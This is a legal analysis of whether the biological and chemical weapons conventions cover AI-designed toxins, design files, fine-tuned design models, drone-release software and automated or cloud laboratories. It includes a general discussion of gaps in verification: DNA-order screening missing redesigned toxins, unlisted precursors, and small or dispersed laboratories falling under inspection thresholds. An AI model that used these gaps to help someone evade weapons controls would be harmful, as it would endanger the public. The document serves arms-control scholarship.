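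Scientists have long disagreed about whether outsiders can recognise weapons research. Leitenberg quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Leitenberg contrasts this with the experience of the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who said it had been relatively easy to follow Germany's secret atomic research during the Second World War from papers that German scientists published openly. Both may be right, since von Neumann was writing about techniques in general and Peierls about one programme whose aim he already suspected. Peierls's experience is more relevant to the treaties, because an accusation under them concerns a particular programme in a particular state.

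A single design will rarely prove much, so investigators would want to know who ordered the work, who received the results and whether the same organisation was studying how to spread the agent. The project may also have left computer records that show what its staff asked the software to find and which candidates they rejected. These records can be ambiguous, because an attacker and a team testing a country's detectors might both deliberately look for something that is hard to detect.

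An international court would expect strong evidence. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" proof of exceptionally grave charges against a state. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), it had allowed a state that could not get direct proof, because the other side controlled the territory, to rely more freely on inferences from the facts. Both principles would probably apply to a secret design programme. But disputes over the BWC seldom reach a court. Under the treaty, complaints go to the UN Security Council and should include all possible evidence, which, as Goldblat notes, only a few states have the means to collect.

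### Can a state acquire or retain a design?

"Acquire" and "retain" are harder to apply to digital designs than "develop" is. It is possible to develop a toxin that does not exist yet, but not to retain one. If a sequence or molecular design is not itself an agent or a chemical, then downloading it does not count as acquiring the agent or chemical, and storing it does not count as retaining it.

In both treaties, "retain" applies to the same list of objects as the other verbs, and that list does not include designs. Keeping a design therefore does not count as retaining a weapon, even if a laboratory could make the weapon from it within weeks.

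The United Nations has treated weapons documents in much this way. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council's resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons along with its "research, development, support and manufacturing facilities". The Council named research facilities explicitly instead of relying on the word "weapons" to cover them. When Iraq handed over a large cache of programme documents in 1995, UN inspectors used them as evidence of what Iraq had done and might still be hiding.

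A stored design can be evidence in the same way, sometimes strong evidence, that a state has developed a weapon in the past or has paused a programme without ending it. If staff keep updating the file as new production methods appear, they are arguably still developing the weapon.

Neither convention requires a state to destroy designs it made before joining. A state that designed an agent before it joined the BWC, did no further work and kept the papers would not be in breach, because it was not bound when it did the development and keeping papers is not retaining an agent. The CWC goes slightly further, because a state that joins must declare the facilities where it developed chemical weapons. But its duty to destroy covers weapons and production facilities, not knowledge.

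### Military preparations

Article I of the CWC also forbids parties to "engage in any military preparations to use chemical weapons", a ban that can apply before any chemical exists. The BWC has no such clause. Poli lists the ban on preparations alongside the ban on use. It would add little if it applied only to states that already had chemical weapons, since possessing them is already a violation. The natural reading is that it covers planning, training and organising forces for chemical attack, including with weapons that a state expects to get later.

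Designing a molecule is usually not enough to fall under the clause, which covers preparations to use a weapon, because design only helps a state make one. The work must also be military, so a chemist's private project would not count.

Other computer work is a better fit. If officers run simulations to decide how much of a nerve agent they would need to attack a particular airfield, and write the answer into a war plan, they are preparing to use chemical weapons, even if their country has none. Civil defence planners might run the same simulation to decide where to put shelters. The two cases again differ in purpose, which is often easier to prove here because an attack plan looks different from a shelter plan.

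### A laboratory that stops at the file

Suppose a state laboratory uses an AI model to design a new variant of a natural toxin. The design is complete, the laboratory has the equipment to make the toxin, and it stops there. Assume that the toxin would fall under both treaties if anyone made it. The laboratory might have either of two purposes:

| | To have a weapon ready in case of war | To find out whether the country's detectors would notice the toxin |
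|---|---|---|
| BWC | Broad reading: the state has developed a banned toxin. Narrow reading: no breach yet. | No breach on either reading |
| CWC | The same split over "develop". Separate breach if the armed forces plan or train to use the toxin. | No breach on either reading |

In the first case, the government will probably say that it has made no toxin, may never make any, and decided only to keep its options open. That is a complete defence under the BWC on the narrow reading, but a weak one on the broad reading, because the parties promised "never in any circumstances" to develop these weapons. The CWC has nearly the same words. A plan to make the toxin only if war breaks out is still a plan to have a banned weapon. The government's decision to stop would help its defence more if it had cancelled the project and disbanded the team than if it had put the file in a safe with instructions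 for production.

The CWC could also resolve the case without settling what "develop" means, because it separately bans military preparations to use chemical weapons. If the army has begun training crews to fire shells meant to carry the toxin, it is making such preparations, even though the shells are empty. If the laboratory kept the design to itself and the army knew nothing about it, the answer still depends on what "develop" means.

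In the second case the purpose is protective, which both treaties allow within limits. The laboratory may well have good reason not to make the toxin, since a computer model may be enough to show that the detectors would miss it. Its position becomes harder to defend if it also works out how to produce the toxin in bulk, because testing the detectors would not require that.

Finally, suppose that the protective study is genuine, but five years later a new government finds the file and orders the army to plan for production. Unlike a cylinder of chlorine, the file does not become a weapon when someone has a new purpose for it, so whether the state is developing a weapon depends on what its staff do with the file. On the broad reading, development starts when they begin to work from the file towards production, and on the narrow reading it starts when they take the first physical step.

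## Are AI-designed proteins and molecules toxins, biological agents or toxic chemicals?

Once someone has made a designed molecule, the legal status of the design file doesn't affect which treaty covers the molecule. The CWC covers it if it is a "toxic chemical", and the BWC covers it if it is a toxin or another biological agent. The CWC defines "toxic chemical" in detail, but the BWC doesn't define "toxin" or "biological agent", so the same molecule can be easy to classify under the CWC and hard to classify under the BWC.

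### What makes a chemical toxic

Article II of the CWC defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its chemical action on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it is made. Schedule 1, the strictest of the treaty's three lists, includes two toxins: saxitoxin, a small molecule that causes shellfish poisoning, and ricin, a protein from castor beans that is about 200 times heavier. Since the treaty treats a protein as large as ricin as a chemical, a protein designed by an AI model is also a chemical under this definition.

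The chemical must cause harm through "chemical action on life processes". Explosives are chemicals too, but they fail this condition because they kill by blast. Poisonous proteins easily meet the condition because they interfere with the body's chemistry.

To be a toxic chemical under the treaty, a substance must be one that "can" cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. The text sets no dose, so a great many medicines qualify. They are lawful under the general purpose criterion because their owners hold them to treat patients. Whether a compound is a toxic chemical depends on its actual effects, whatever its maker believes. A drug company that unknowingly makes a lethal compound therefore has a toxic chemical, but has it for a lawful purpose. If an army makes a harmless compound because its software wrongly predicted that it would be lethal, the compound is not a toxic chemical,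 though the army may have breached the ban on developing chemical weapons.

Finally, a toxic chemical must be able to harm "humans or animals", so a compound that kills only wheat does not qualify. The CWC's preamble mentions herbicides, but only to recognise that other rules of international law prohibit their use as a method of warfare.

### What counts as a toxin

Scientists normally use "toxin" for a poison that a living thing makes. IUPAC's *toxin* (2014), an entry in the international compendium of chemical terms, defines it as produced by an organism. A poison that no organism has ever made doesn't fit this meaning well, and the BWC doesn't define the word. In *Status of Toxins under the BWC* (1989), the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote that toxins had entered the treaty "as an afterthought", and he knew of no definition in the negotiating history.

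The parties' main clarification is their 1986 declaration on artificially created toxins and synthetic analogues. Its sentence on analogues, quoted in Pearson's *Relevant Scientific and Technological Developments for the First CWC Review Conference* (2002), applies to toxins of microbial, animal or vegetable nature, whether or not they are proteins. The parties omitted that sentence from their 1991 and 1996 declarations, but Alexanian and colleagues note that the BWC's support unit included the point about analogues in its 2022 compilation of past understandings.

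Lederberg thought the 1986 wording "begs the question of what is an analogue". A synthetic copy of a toxin with a few atoms changed is clearly an analogue. But Lederberg expected chemists to design molecules from an understanding of how a toxin works, without copying its structure, so the new molecule would be related to the natural one only "conceptually". Protein-design models now work in much this way when a user specifies a target in the body and the model generates a new protein to bind it.

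Hart and Trapp's definition, which extends to structural analogues and derivatives, would exclude such a molecule. A definition based on function would include it, but many ordinary poisons might then count as toxins too. Lederberg suggested several solutions. One was to treat every novel chemical agent, beyond those in existing stockpiles and their close relatives, as already banned by the BWC, and another was to count as a toxin any chemical aimed at specific receptors in cells, other than the target of nerve gas. The parties adopted neither. Lederberg acknowledged in the memo that a general treaty on chemical weapons might make the question moot, and the CWC largely did so four years later for poisons that harm people or animals.

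### Three designs

If a model changes part of a known toxin, a laboratory makes the new version, and it still poisons people, both treaties cover it. It is a toxic chemical under the CWC and an altered toxin under the BWC, a category that the BWC's parties have expressly included since 1991.

It is unclear whether a redesigned ricin still falls under the entry for ricin in Schedule 1, which lists the toxin by name without specifying how far a variant may depart from the natural protein. A state may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and no more than one tonne of them in total. It must also declare the main facilities that make them and open these to inspectors. These rules would not apply to a variant outside the entry, but the ban on chemical weapons still would.

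If an AI model proposes a poisonous protein with no natural ancestor, the CWC covers it just as it covers ricin. Whether the BWC covers it is less certain, because the ordinary meaning of "toxin" and the word "analogue" both imply a natural original. However, the BWC's parties have said that toxins can be artificially created, and they did not limit this to copies of natural ones.

The way laboratories make proteins also favours coverage. OPCW's *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014), a report by a group of its scientific advisers, describes purely chemical synthesis of full-length proteins as hard to scale up. A laboratory would therefore probably use engineered cells to make the new protein, which would then be a poison produced by an organism. Excluding an identical protein made by chemical synthesis would be strange, because Article I applies regardless of the method of production.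 On balance, the BWC probably covers the new protein.

This uncertainty rarely matters for a state that belongs to both treaties, but it matters a good deal for North Korea, which has joined the BWC but not the CWC. It could also matter for police weapons, because the CWC lists law enforcement as a permitted purpose while the BWC refers only to "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A government that wanted to equip its police with an incapacitating protein would have to argue under the BWC that policing is a peaceful purpose.

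The last design is a new small molecule that resembles no natural poison. The CWC covers it if it is toxic, but the BWC does not because the molecule is neither a toxin nor an analogue of one. Its small size alone would not exclude it from the BWC, since saxitoxin is also small and the 1986 understanding includes toxins that are not proteins.

| Design, once someone makes it | If it harms people or animals | If it harms only plants |
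|---|---|---|
| Redesigned version of a known toxin | Both treaties | BWC only |
| Poisonous protein with no natural ancestor | CWC, and probably BWC | Probably BWC only |
| Small molecule unrelated to any natural toxin | CWC only | Neither |

The parties to the BWC declared in 2006 that it covers agents and toxins that affect plants. An army that sprayed a new synthetic herbicide on an enemy's crops might still breach neither the BWC nor the CWC, though it could breach other rules of war.

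Weapons against materials raise a similar problem. The CWC does not cover a substance that only rots rubber or spoils fuel, because its chemical action does not harm people or animals. Article I of the BWC does not specify targets, so a microbe engineered to destroy an enemy's fuel can count as a biological agent with no peaceful justification. But the 2006 wording mentions only living targets. So did a draft definition from the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated the failed verification protocol and never agreed on the definition. The Royal Society's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, a report on a 2015 meeting of 72 delegates from 30 countries, recommended exploring whether existing law fails to cover weapons that damage equipment and supplies. An isolated enzyme that dissolves plastic would be harder to cover than a microbe. It is not a poison, so it could only count as one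 of the "other biological agents".

### Peptides that imitate the body's own regulators

Bioregulators are substances the body makes to control processes such as blood pressure, sleep and mood. Many are peptides (short chains of amino acids), and a design model can propose variants of them. Bioregulators are hard to classify because the body needs them but can also be harmed by them. Insulin, for example, keeps people with diabetes alive, but an overdose can be fatal.

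The CWC's definition of a toxic chemical covers AI-designed proteins and molecules that can cause death or "temporary incapacitation" through their chemical action. Insulin meets this definition because it can cause death, although hospitals hold it for a medical purpose. A designed peptide that made people lose consciousness would also meet it, even if everyone recovered.

Under the BWC, the question is whether a substance that is harmless at normal levels can be a toxin. Pearson's chart of the spectrum from classical chemical weapons to traditional biological ones places bioregulators and peptides where the two treaties overlap. The OPCW group agreed in 2014 that both conventions include toxins and other "mid-spectrum" agents. Neither the chart nor the group's view is an agreement among the BWC's parties. At a workshop in Prague in 2001, experts proposed that the parties declare that the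 BWC covers "prions, proteins and bioregulators" and their synthetic analogues. The parties did not take up this wording in 2006.

Their omission is weak evidence that the BWC excludes them, because the Prague proposal was meant to remove doubts that a state might exploit and did not concede that the treaty left them out. The BWC probably covers a natural bioregulator that a state holds as a weapon. An artificial peptide that imitates its effect is less clearly covered, because it would have to count as an analogue of a substance whose own status the parties have never confirmed.

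The 2014 group thought that some commentators had overstated the danger from peptides, which are expensive to make and break down quickly in the body. It rated the threat to the CWC as low at the time, but recommended that the OPCW build up its knowledge of bioregulators. The group's assessment predates today's design tools.

### Mirror organisms

Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves, but living things build their proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form. A mirror organism, which nobody has created, would be a cell made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and argued that nobody should create them.

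One future scenario that worried participants at the Royal Society meeting was a weapon whose components differ significantly from existing biological systems. A state might argue that such a weapon is not "biological". That argument is weak for a mirror bacterium, because a cell that feeds, grows and divides is biological in the ordinary sense, and the BWC covers artificially created agents. Lederberg's memo also points out that the historical context links biological agents with things that multiply while doing harm, as a mirror bacterium would. The CWC is a poor fit for a whole organism, which few people would call a chemical, though it would cover any poison the organism released. A mirror-image peptide is an ordinary chemical because it cannot reproduce.

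Mirror organisms are hard to assess under the BWC because of its exception for peaceful purposes. The quantity a laboratory holds is weak evidence of its purpose, since one cell can become billions. The laboratory might also have a peaceful aim, such as making mirror-image molecules for medicines. The BWC bans agents that have no peaceful justification but does not separately ban agents that are too dangerous to create. A state that made a mirror bacterium for medical research could therefore argue, with some force, that it had complied with Article I, even if an accidental release would be catastrophic.

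### Why a chemical can be illegal without being listed

The CWC's Schedules name individual chemicals and chemical families. The definition of a toxic chemical mentions the Schedules only in a parenthesis, which explains that they identify chemicals for verification. *Transdisciplinary developments in science and technology present new opportunities and challenges*, a summary by OPCW staff members Hotchkiss and Clapham, states that any chemical intended for chemical weapons purposes is a chemical weapon, whether or not it is listed. This applies to chlorine, for example, which has never been on the Schedules.

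The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in secret, show that the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban covers toxic chemicals that its Schedules do not yet list. In March 2018 someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. The agent was not on the Schedules, but Britain treated the attack as a use of chemical weapons and accused Russia, which denied responsibility. OPCW experts confirmed Britain's identification of the poison.

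In November 2019 the CWC's parties agreed by consensus to add four entries to Schedule 1, covering Novichok families and a group of carbamate nerve agents. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States had put forward one proposal and Russia another. These were the first chemicals the parties had added since the treaty entered into force, and the change took effect in June 2020. The agents were already illegal as weapons, but the change brought them under the rules on declarations and inspections.

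National laws do not always preserve the distinction. The U.S. Code's *22 USC 6701* repeats the treaty's broad definition and treats the list separately. Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* act instead defines a toxic chemical as "any scheduled chemical" with the harmful effects. Unless another provision covers unscheduled chemicals, a prosecutor there could struggle to convict someone over a new AI-designed poison. Botswana's obligations under the CWC would not change, because a state can't narrow a treaty by defining its terms differently in its domestic law.

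### What lists and inspections miss

A newly designed protein or molecule can be clearly illegal as a weapon and still pass every routine check. Customs officers look for listed names, and companies that screen DNA orders mostly look for sequences similar to known ones, so a redesigned toxin may go undetected. The OPCW working group on AI reported in 2026 that thousands of potential chemicals related to known chemical warfare agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. It also warned that software for planning chemical syntheses could find ways to make known agents from only unlisted ingredients.

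Those ingredients would still legally be precursors, because the CWC's definition covers any reactant used at any stage of producing a toxic chemical. The software would therefore have found what the group calls "blind spots" in verification, but not an exception to the ban.

The CWC's rules on production facilities also cover some chemicals that are not on its Schedules. Equipment for making an unlisted chemical can count as a "chemical weapons production facility" if the chemical can be used as a weapon and the state has no permitted use for more than a tonne of it a year. The definition excludes plants that can make less than a tonne a year. This exclusion suits older agents, which armies needed in bulk, better than a toxin that kills in tiny doses. A small laboratory could make such a toxin as a weapon without being a production facility, although the toxin itself would be a chemical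 weapon.

AI-designed molecules are also a problem to identify. Inspectors usually identify a chemical by comparing its spectrum, a kind of fingerprint, with a reference library, but these libraries contain only a fraction of existing molecules, according to the 2026 report. In OPCW (2023), the organisation's scientific advisers called for an urgent assessment of how safely field staff could work around newly listed and unlisted threats, including toxins. Hotchkiss and Clapham describe the need to distinguish a deliberate release of a toxin from its natural presence in the environment. This would be easier with a wholly artificial toxin, because no organism makes it.

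### Toxins from fermentation tanks and "produced by synthesis"

The CWC's negotiators thought mainly of chemical plants, but companies increasingly make chemicals with engineered microbes and enzymes. In 2011 the OPCW set up a group on the convergence of chemistry and biology. The group's 2014 report cited an estimate that biological processes would account for about 10 per cent of chemical production by 2020. The group concluded that the growing overlap between the two treaties would require more contact between their experts. It saw no advantage at the time in making classical nerve or blister agents biologically, and found that extracting ricin from castor beans was simpler than engineering a microbe to make it. It also said that new toxic chemicals would "still be covered" by the general purpose criterion.

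States must declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of certain unlisted organic chemicals "produced by synthesis", but governments disagreed about whether fermentation counted as synthesis. The group concluded that the phrase should cover "any process designed for the formation of a chemical substance". The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board endorsed this view in 2012, before the group's final report appeared, and the Board's chair repeated it to the 2018 review conference. The group accepted that exemptions might be justified for plants with little relevance to the treaty, such as breweries and biofuel producers.

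Alexanian and colleagues cite this conclusion to argue that the treaties cover synthetic DNA, reasoning that "any process" includes nucleic acid synthesis. It supports their case less than it appears to, because it concerns only which plants a state must declare. The definition of a toxic chemical already disregards the method of production, so it covered a toxin from a fermentation tank before the advisers considered the matter. The advisers' reading would also do little to expose a secret toxin programme, which would never need 200 tonnes.

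### Is a molecule that nobody has made a chemical?

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals made none of the 40,000 molecules that its software proposed, but chemists would still call each one a chemical, because they use the word for structures as well as physical substances. The CWC also sometimes uses "chemical" for more than existing substances. The 2019 additions to Schedule 1 include whole families described by a general formula, and a family can include members that nobody has ever made.

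But naming a type of chemical is different from having some of it. A customs list can include a rifle model that no factory has built, but nobody breaks the law by possessing that rifle until one exists. Similarly, under the definition of a chemical weapon, a state with only a structure on a screen has a type of chemical but no quantity of it. Article II also describes toxic chemicals as produced "in facilities, in munitions or elsewhere", and predicting a molecule on a computer does not produce it.

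Pearson reports that experts at the Prague workshop proposed adding a sentence to the understandings on the BWC that "bioinformatics and databases and their applications are covered". The sentence would have been ambiguous, because it was to follow a statement that Article I applies to scientific developments, and it did not define a database entry as a toxin. The parties instead chose the general phrase about "other fields of science".

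The CWC covers chemicals that *can* cause harm, and a toxicity score only estimates whether a molecule can. If a laboratory makes a few milligrams of one of the 40,000 molecules to check its score, and the software was right, the sample is a toxic chemical even before anyone tests it. From then on, the laboratory needs a permitted purpose for the sample, and an inspector can ask why it made that much.

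## Can an AI model, design program or automated laboratory be banned equipment?

Both conventions ban some equipment as well as agents and chemicals, so a tool could be illegal even if nobody has made anything with it. Paragraph 2 of BWC Article I covers equipment designed to use biological agents or toxins in "armed conflict" or for other "hostile purposes". The CWC's definition of a chemical weapon includes equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection with" the employment of chemical munitions and devices. Both clauses cover equipment for using a weapon, but most of the AI tools that worry governments would help someone invent one.

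### Why design matters more than purpose

The general purpose criterion applies to agents and chemicals but not to equipment. If an army sets aside an ordinary crop sprayer to spread a nerve agent in an attack, the nerve agent is a chemical weapon, and the plan may be a banned military preparation. The sprayer itself is not banned equipment, because nobody designed it for such attacks.

The CWC's wording is especially narrow. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, "directly" is intended to mean "solely". Artillery and aircraft that could deliver chemical weapons therefore fall outside the definition if they also have other uses. The definition does cover an empty spray tank built to release poison, which the state must declare and destroy like any other chemical weapon. This is only one government's reading, and "directly" normally describes how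 close a connection is, not whether it is the only one. Still, the reading makes sense for aircraft, since otherwise most air forces would count as possessing chemical weapons.

The OPCW's plain-language guide to the definition is much broader. Its examples of chemical weapons include items with peaceful civilian uses "when used or intended for chemical weapons use", a description that could easily fit an AI model. But the guide refers readers to Article II for the legal definition, where the intended-purpose test applies only to toxic chemicals and their precursors.

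### Models that help to design agents

Neither treaty bans a general-purpose AI model as equipment, because its developers didn't design it to spread poison or disease. The same is true of a biological design tool, although its output is closer to what the treaties cover.

The hardest case is a model that a weapons programme has adapted for its own work. Suppose the programme fine-tunes an open-weight biological design tool (trains it further on a narrower set of data) so that it proposes deadlier toxins. The model's design now has a hostile purpose, but the model only helps to find a toxin, and the programme needs something else to carry the toxin to its victims. The model is therefore not equipment designed to *use* toxins and is not itself a banned item, although the state may well be developing a weapon.

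A state that joins the BWC therefore doesn't have to delete such a model, though it must destroy its banned equipment or divert it to peaceful purposes. A state that joins the CWC doesn't have to declare the model as a weapon, but it may have to declare the place where its staff used it. This duty covers facilities used "primarily" for developing chemical weapons. According to the U.S. government, it leaves out places with a marginal role, such as a wind tunnel that once tested chemical bombs. A computing centre that worked mainly on designing chemical weapons would probably have to be declared.

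### The case for a wider reading

The best argument for including such a model is that "equipment" could now include software. It is a generic term in treaties of unlimited duration, and the reasoning in the San Juan river case would allow its meaning to grow as technology changes. Armed forces now depend on software as much as on hardware, and a guided missile is of little use without its software.

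The BWC's aim of ruling out biological weapons completely also supports a wider reading of "equipment". It seems odd to ban an empty spray tank, which is harmless until someone fills it, but not the AI model that designed the agent to go in it.

A supporter of the wider reading can also point out that the BWC refers to "hostile purposes" separately from "armed conflict". A programme that works on an agent to make a weapon is arguably already using the agent for a hostile purpose, so a model built for that work would be equipment designed for such use.

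The argument about the word "equipment" is plausible, but practice is mixed. US licensing rules quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, list "commodity, software, or technology" as separate things. An American control list reproduced in the University of Alabama's *Chemical Agents* instead treats software as part of the equipment, referring to detection equipment "containing" algorithms and software. National lists like these are weak evidence of what either treaty means.

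But even if software can be equipment, the argument fails because the equipment must be designed to "use" an agent, and a design model works only with descriptions of agents. The phrase "hostile purposes" is more naturally read as covering sabotage, assassination and other attacks outside war. If "use" included making a weapon, the clause would also cover the fermenters and centrifuges of a weapons programme. When the CWC's drafters wanted to cover production equipment, they wrote a separate definition of production facilities, which they would hardly have needed if the equipment clause already covered the tools for making weapons.

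The purpose of the treaties doesn't require stretching the clause either. If they are to cover a model built to design weapons, reading "develop" broadly is easier to justify than treating the model as delivery equipment.

### Software that releases an agent

Software fits the equipment clauses best when it helps to deliver a weapon. An example would be a program written solely to guide a drone to a target and release a toxic chemical there.

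If the release program is installed in a purpose-built sprayer, it is part of the device, just as an electronic fuse is part of a shell. A ground computer that runs the program is also equipment on any view. A copy that is merely stored somewhere, with no machine set up to run it, is harder to classify. The French text of the CWC, which appears in the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Convention sur les armes chimiques*, uses the word *matériel* for equipment. In computing, *matériel* means hardware as opposed to software, but French speakers also use it for military equipment in general, so the word doesn't settle whether a stored copy counts.

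The CWC's equipment clause creates another difficulty because it covers only equipment for munitions and devices that are themselves "specifically designed" to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals. Suppose an army buys agricultural drones and writes a program that makes them release nerve agent over a refugee camp. The manufacturer designed the drones to spray pesticide. If that means they are not chemical devices, the program is not equipment for a chemical device, even though it has no other use.

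By installing the program, the army has arguably turned the drones into new devices. That argument is persuasive if the army has also altered their tanks or nozzles, but less so if it has only loaded the program. The BWC avoids this problem because its clause covers any equipment designed to use an agent for hostile purposes, whatever it is attached to, so the same program written for a pathogen would be easier to classify.

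Once the army has filled the drones with nerve agent, the classification of the program matters little, because the agent is a chemical weapon and using it is illegal. The classification matters most when inspectors find the drones and the program but no agent. Even if the program is not banned equipment, they could ask whether the army was making military preparations to use chemical weapons, which the CWC bans whatever equipment is involved.

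### When someone adapts a general model

The word "designed" also leaves open whose design counts. Suppose a company releases an open-weight model that can control drones for farming and surveying, and a defence ministry downloads it and fine-tunes it to spread a pathogen over enemy territory. The company didn't design its model for that, but adapting a tool is a way of designing one. If software can be equipment, the BWC clause covers the ministry's version but not the company's original or other people's copies of it. Similarly, if an army fits a spray tank for poison to a lorry, other lorries of that type don't become weapons.

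The ministry might instead leave the model unchanged and tell it what to do. It would then be using a general tool without designing anything. But if it writes a small program that connects the model to the drones and gives the model standing orders for the attack, that program is designed for hostile use even though the model is not.

The French and Spanish versions of the BWC complicate this. Where the English text has "designed to use", the French text published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs has *destinés à l'emploi*, and the Spanish wording in a fact sheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is *destinados a utilizar*. Both are closer to "intended for". The French text also uses *destinés* in paragraph 1, where the English test is whether an agent has a peaceful "justification". A lawyer could argue that the present holder's intention is therefore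 enough, and that an unmodified model becomes banned equipment once a ministry reserves it for an attack.

This argument is reasonable because the language versions are equally authentic and the English word "designed" can mean "intended". But under it, an ordinary aircraft would become banned equipment whenever an air force assigned it to a biological attack, and would stop being banned when the plan changed. One way to reconcile the versions is to require that someone has made, adapted or set up the item for hostile use. An untouched copy of a public model would not meet that test. The argument is weaker for the CWC, because its French text uses *conçu*, which means "designed".

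If the ministry had adapted the model to release a nerve agent, the American reading of "directly" as "solely" would probably be a weak defence under the CWC. The ministry could argue that the fine-tuned model was not solely for chemical attack, since it could probably still plan a crop survey. But that ability would be left over from the original model and is little evidence of what the adaptation was for, just as being able to hold water is little evidence of what a spray tank was built for.

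### Automated laboratories as production facilities

The equipment clauses don't cover an automated laboratory, even one built by a weapons programme, because it makes and tests things instead of delivering them. Bijl and colleagues point out that such laboratories still use biological agents, which is a good reason to apply the BWC's ban to the agents they make, but not to the robots.

The BWC has no separate category for production plants. The BWC Ad Hoc Group negotiated a verification protocol, which failed. A draft of it had sections on equipment and thresholds, but their headings were still in square brackets, meaning negotiators had not agreed on them.

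The CWC does have such a category, the chemical weapons production facility. Article II defines this as equipment, and any building that houses it, "designed, constructed or used" since 1946 to fill chemical weapons or to carry out the final stage of producing certain chemicals. Those chemicals are the ones listed in Schedule 1 and any others that can serve as weapons and have no permitted use above a tonne a year.

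The word "used" makes this definition wider than the equipment clauses. A robotic laboratory designed for drug research can become a production facility because of how someone later uses it. The state must close the facility within 90 days of the treaty entering into force for that state. It must eventually destroy the facility, unless the OPCW's governing bodies approve converting it to permitted work in an exceptional case of compelling need. A state that is already a party may not build a new production facility. According to the U.S. government, the definition refers only to the part of a site that houses the final production or filling stage.

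The treaty's Verification Annex, reproduced in the U.S. government's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, explains what "equipment" means in this definition. It lists reactors, filling machines, corrosion-resistant vessels, air filters and similar hardware. The item closest to software is "custom-designed process control panels". The list of specialised equipment is open-ended, so a robot arm built for the final production stage would easily qualify. A control program would probably count as part of the machine that runs it. But copies of the program held elsewhere would survive the machine's destruction, and the annex has no rule for them.

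Article II makes three exceptions:

- facilities whose capacity for synthesising the chemicals in question is less than one tonne;
- facilities where such a chemical is an unavoidable by-product of permitted work, makes up no more than 3 per cent of the total product, and comes from a site that is open to declaration and inspection;
- the single small-scale facility that each state may have for making Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes.

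Capacity means the amount of a specific chemical that the facility could make in a year using its actual or planned process, regardless of how much it has made. A laboratory that runs day and night would reach the limit of one tonne a year by making only about 2.7 kilograms a day, but one that works in grams is far below it. Because capacity is measured separately for each chemical, a flexible laboratory could make small amounts of hundreds of toxic chemicals and stay below the limit for all of them.

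The tonne exception is worded in terms of synthesis capacity, so it doesn't protect a small plant that fills munitions. If having no synthesis capacity counted as having less than a tonne, every plant that only fills weapons would be exempt, which can't be what the drafters meant when they included filling in the definition.

### Why a small laboratory is not automatically lawful

People sometimes misread the tonne threshold as meaning that the CWC regards small facilities as peaceful. For example, in an article for CISS, a research centre in Islamabad, Anam Murad Khan writes that the treaty "assumes a chemical manufacturing facility is peaceful" if it produces no more than a tonne, and warns that weapons makers could spread their work over many small "AI data centers".

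The exception decides only whether a site counts as a "production facility", which carries special duties to close and destroy it. It doesn't make the site's products lawful. The definition of a chemical weapon has no minimum quantity, so a gram of nerve agent made for an attack is a chemical weapon wherever it was made. The U.S. government describes the exceptions as a way to avoid destroying facilities that do permitted work and make insignificant amounts of the most dangerous chemicals.

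Small laboratories can also be inspected. Any party can ask the OPCW to carry out a challenge inspection of any facility or location on another party's territory. If inspectors found that a small laboratory was making a toxic chemical for weapons, the rules on declaring and destroying chemical weapons would apply to what it had made. The treaty also restricts peaceful work with Schedule 1 chemicals, allowing production of small amounts only at specified kinds of facility.

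Khan's worry about dispersed production is still partly justified. Data centres don't make chemicals, but ten laboratories that could each make half a tonne might all fall outside the definition of a production facility, provided they weren't parts of one plant. Their combined output would be illegal as a weapon, but routine inspections might miss it, so the threshold weakens verification without permitting anyone to make weapons. The BWC has no threshold, so being small doesn't exempt a biological laboratory.

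### Cloud and self-driving laboratories

In its 2026 report on AI, the OPCW working group distinguished two kinds of automated laboratory, though one site can be both. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet, and machines at the operator's site carry them out at any hour. The group cited a RAND study that identified 15 organisations offering such services. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the results of the last one.

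The group found that these laboratories were still most common in advanced research, but that commercial platforms and modular hardware were making them easier to run. The laboratories also reduce the need for hands-on skill, long one of the main obstacles to making chemical weapons. The group concluded that such changes "may challenge traditional approaches to Convention compliance".

The treaty's bans on producing and acquiring weapons apply no matter who does the laboratory work. If a government's weapons programme orders a toxic chemical from a cloud laboratory abroad, it is trying to acquire a chemical weapon, and it has acquired one if it receives the chemical, even if the laboratory's operator believes the order is for medical research.

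The country where the laboratory is located also has duties. The CWC requires each party to destroy chemical weapons in any place under its jurisdiction or control, whoever owns them. According to the U.S. government, the drafters tied this duty to places because they could not agree on when a state controls an object. One disputed example was a chemical agent developed by a company located in one state and partly owned by another. The rule suits remote laboratories well because it applies where the machines are, even if the customer is hard to trace.

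Monitoring is a bigger problem than legal responsibility. Authorities have traditionally watched for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment. A cloud laboratory's customer may buy neither, because the operator already has the machines and orders supplies for many clients. The group warned that monitoring purchases may give "only a partial picture". It said controls on who can log in, what jobs they can submit and what records the system keeps are increasingly relevant additions.

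An automated laboratory can also switch to different work without any visible change. Converting a traditional plant might require new pipes or reactors that an inspector could see, whereas a flexible robotic laboratory might need only new instructions and different ingredients. The CWC forbids states from modifying existing facilities for weapons production, but whether loading a new program counts as modifying a facility is debatable. Producing the weapons would be illegal either way, so the main problem is that inspectors would lose a visible warning.

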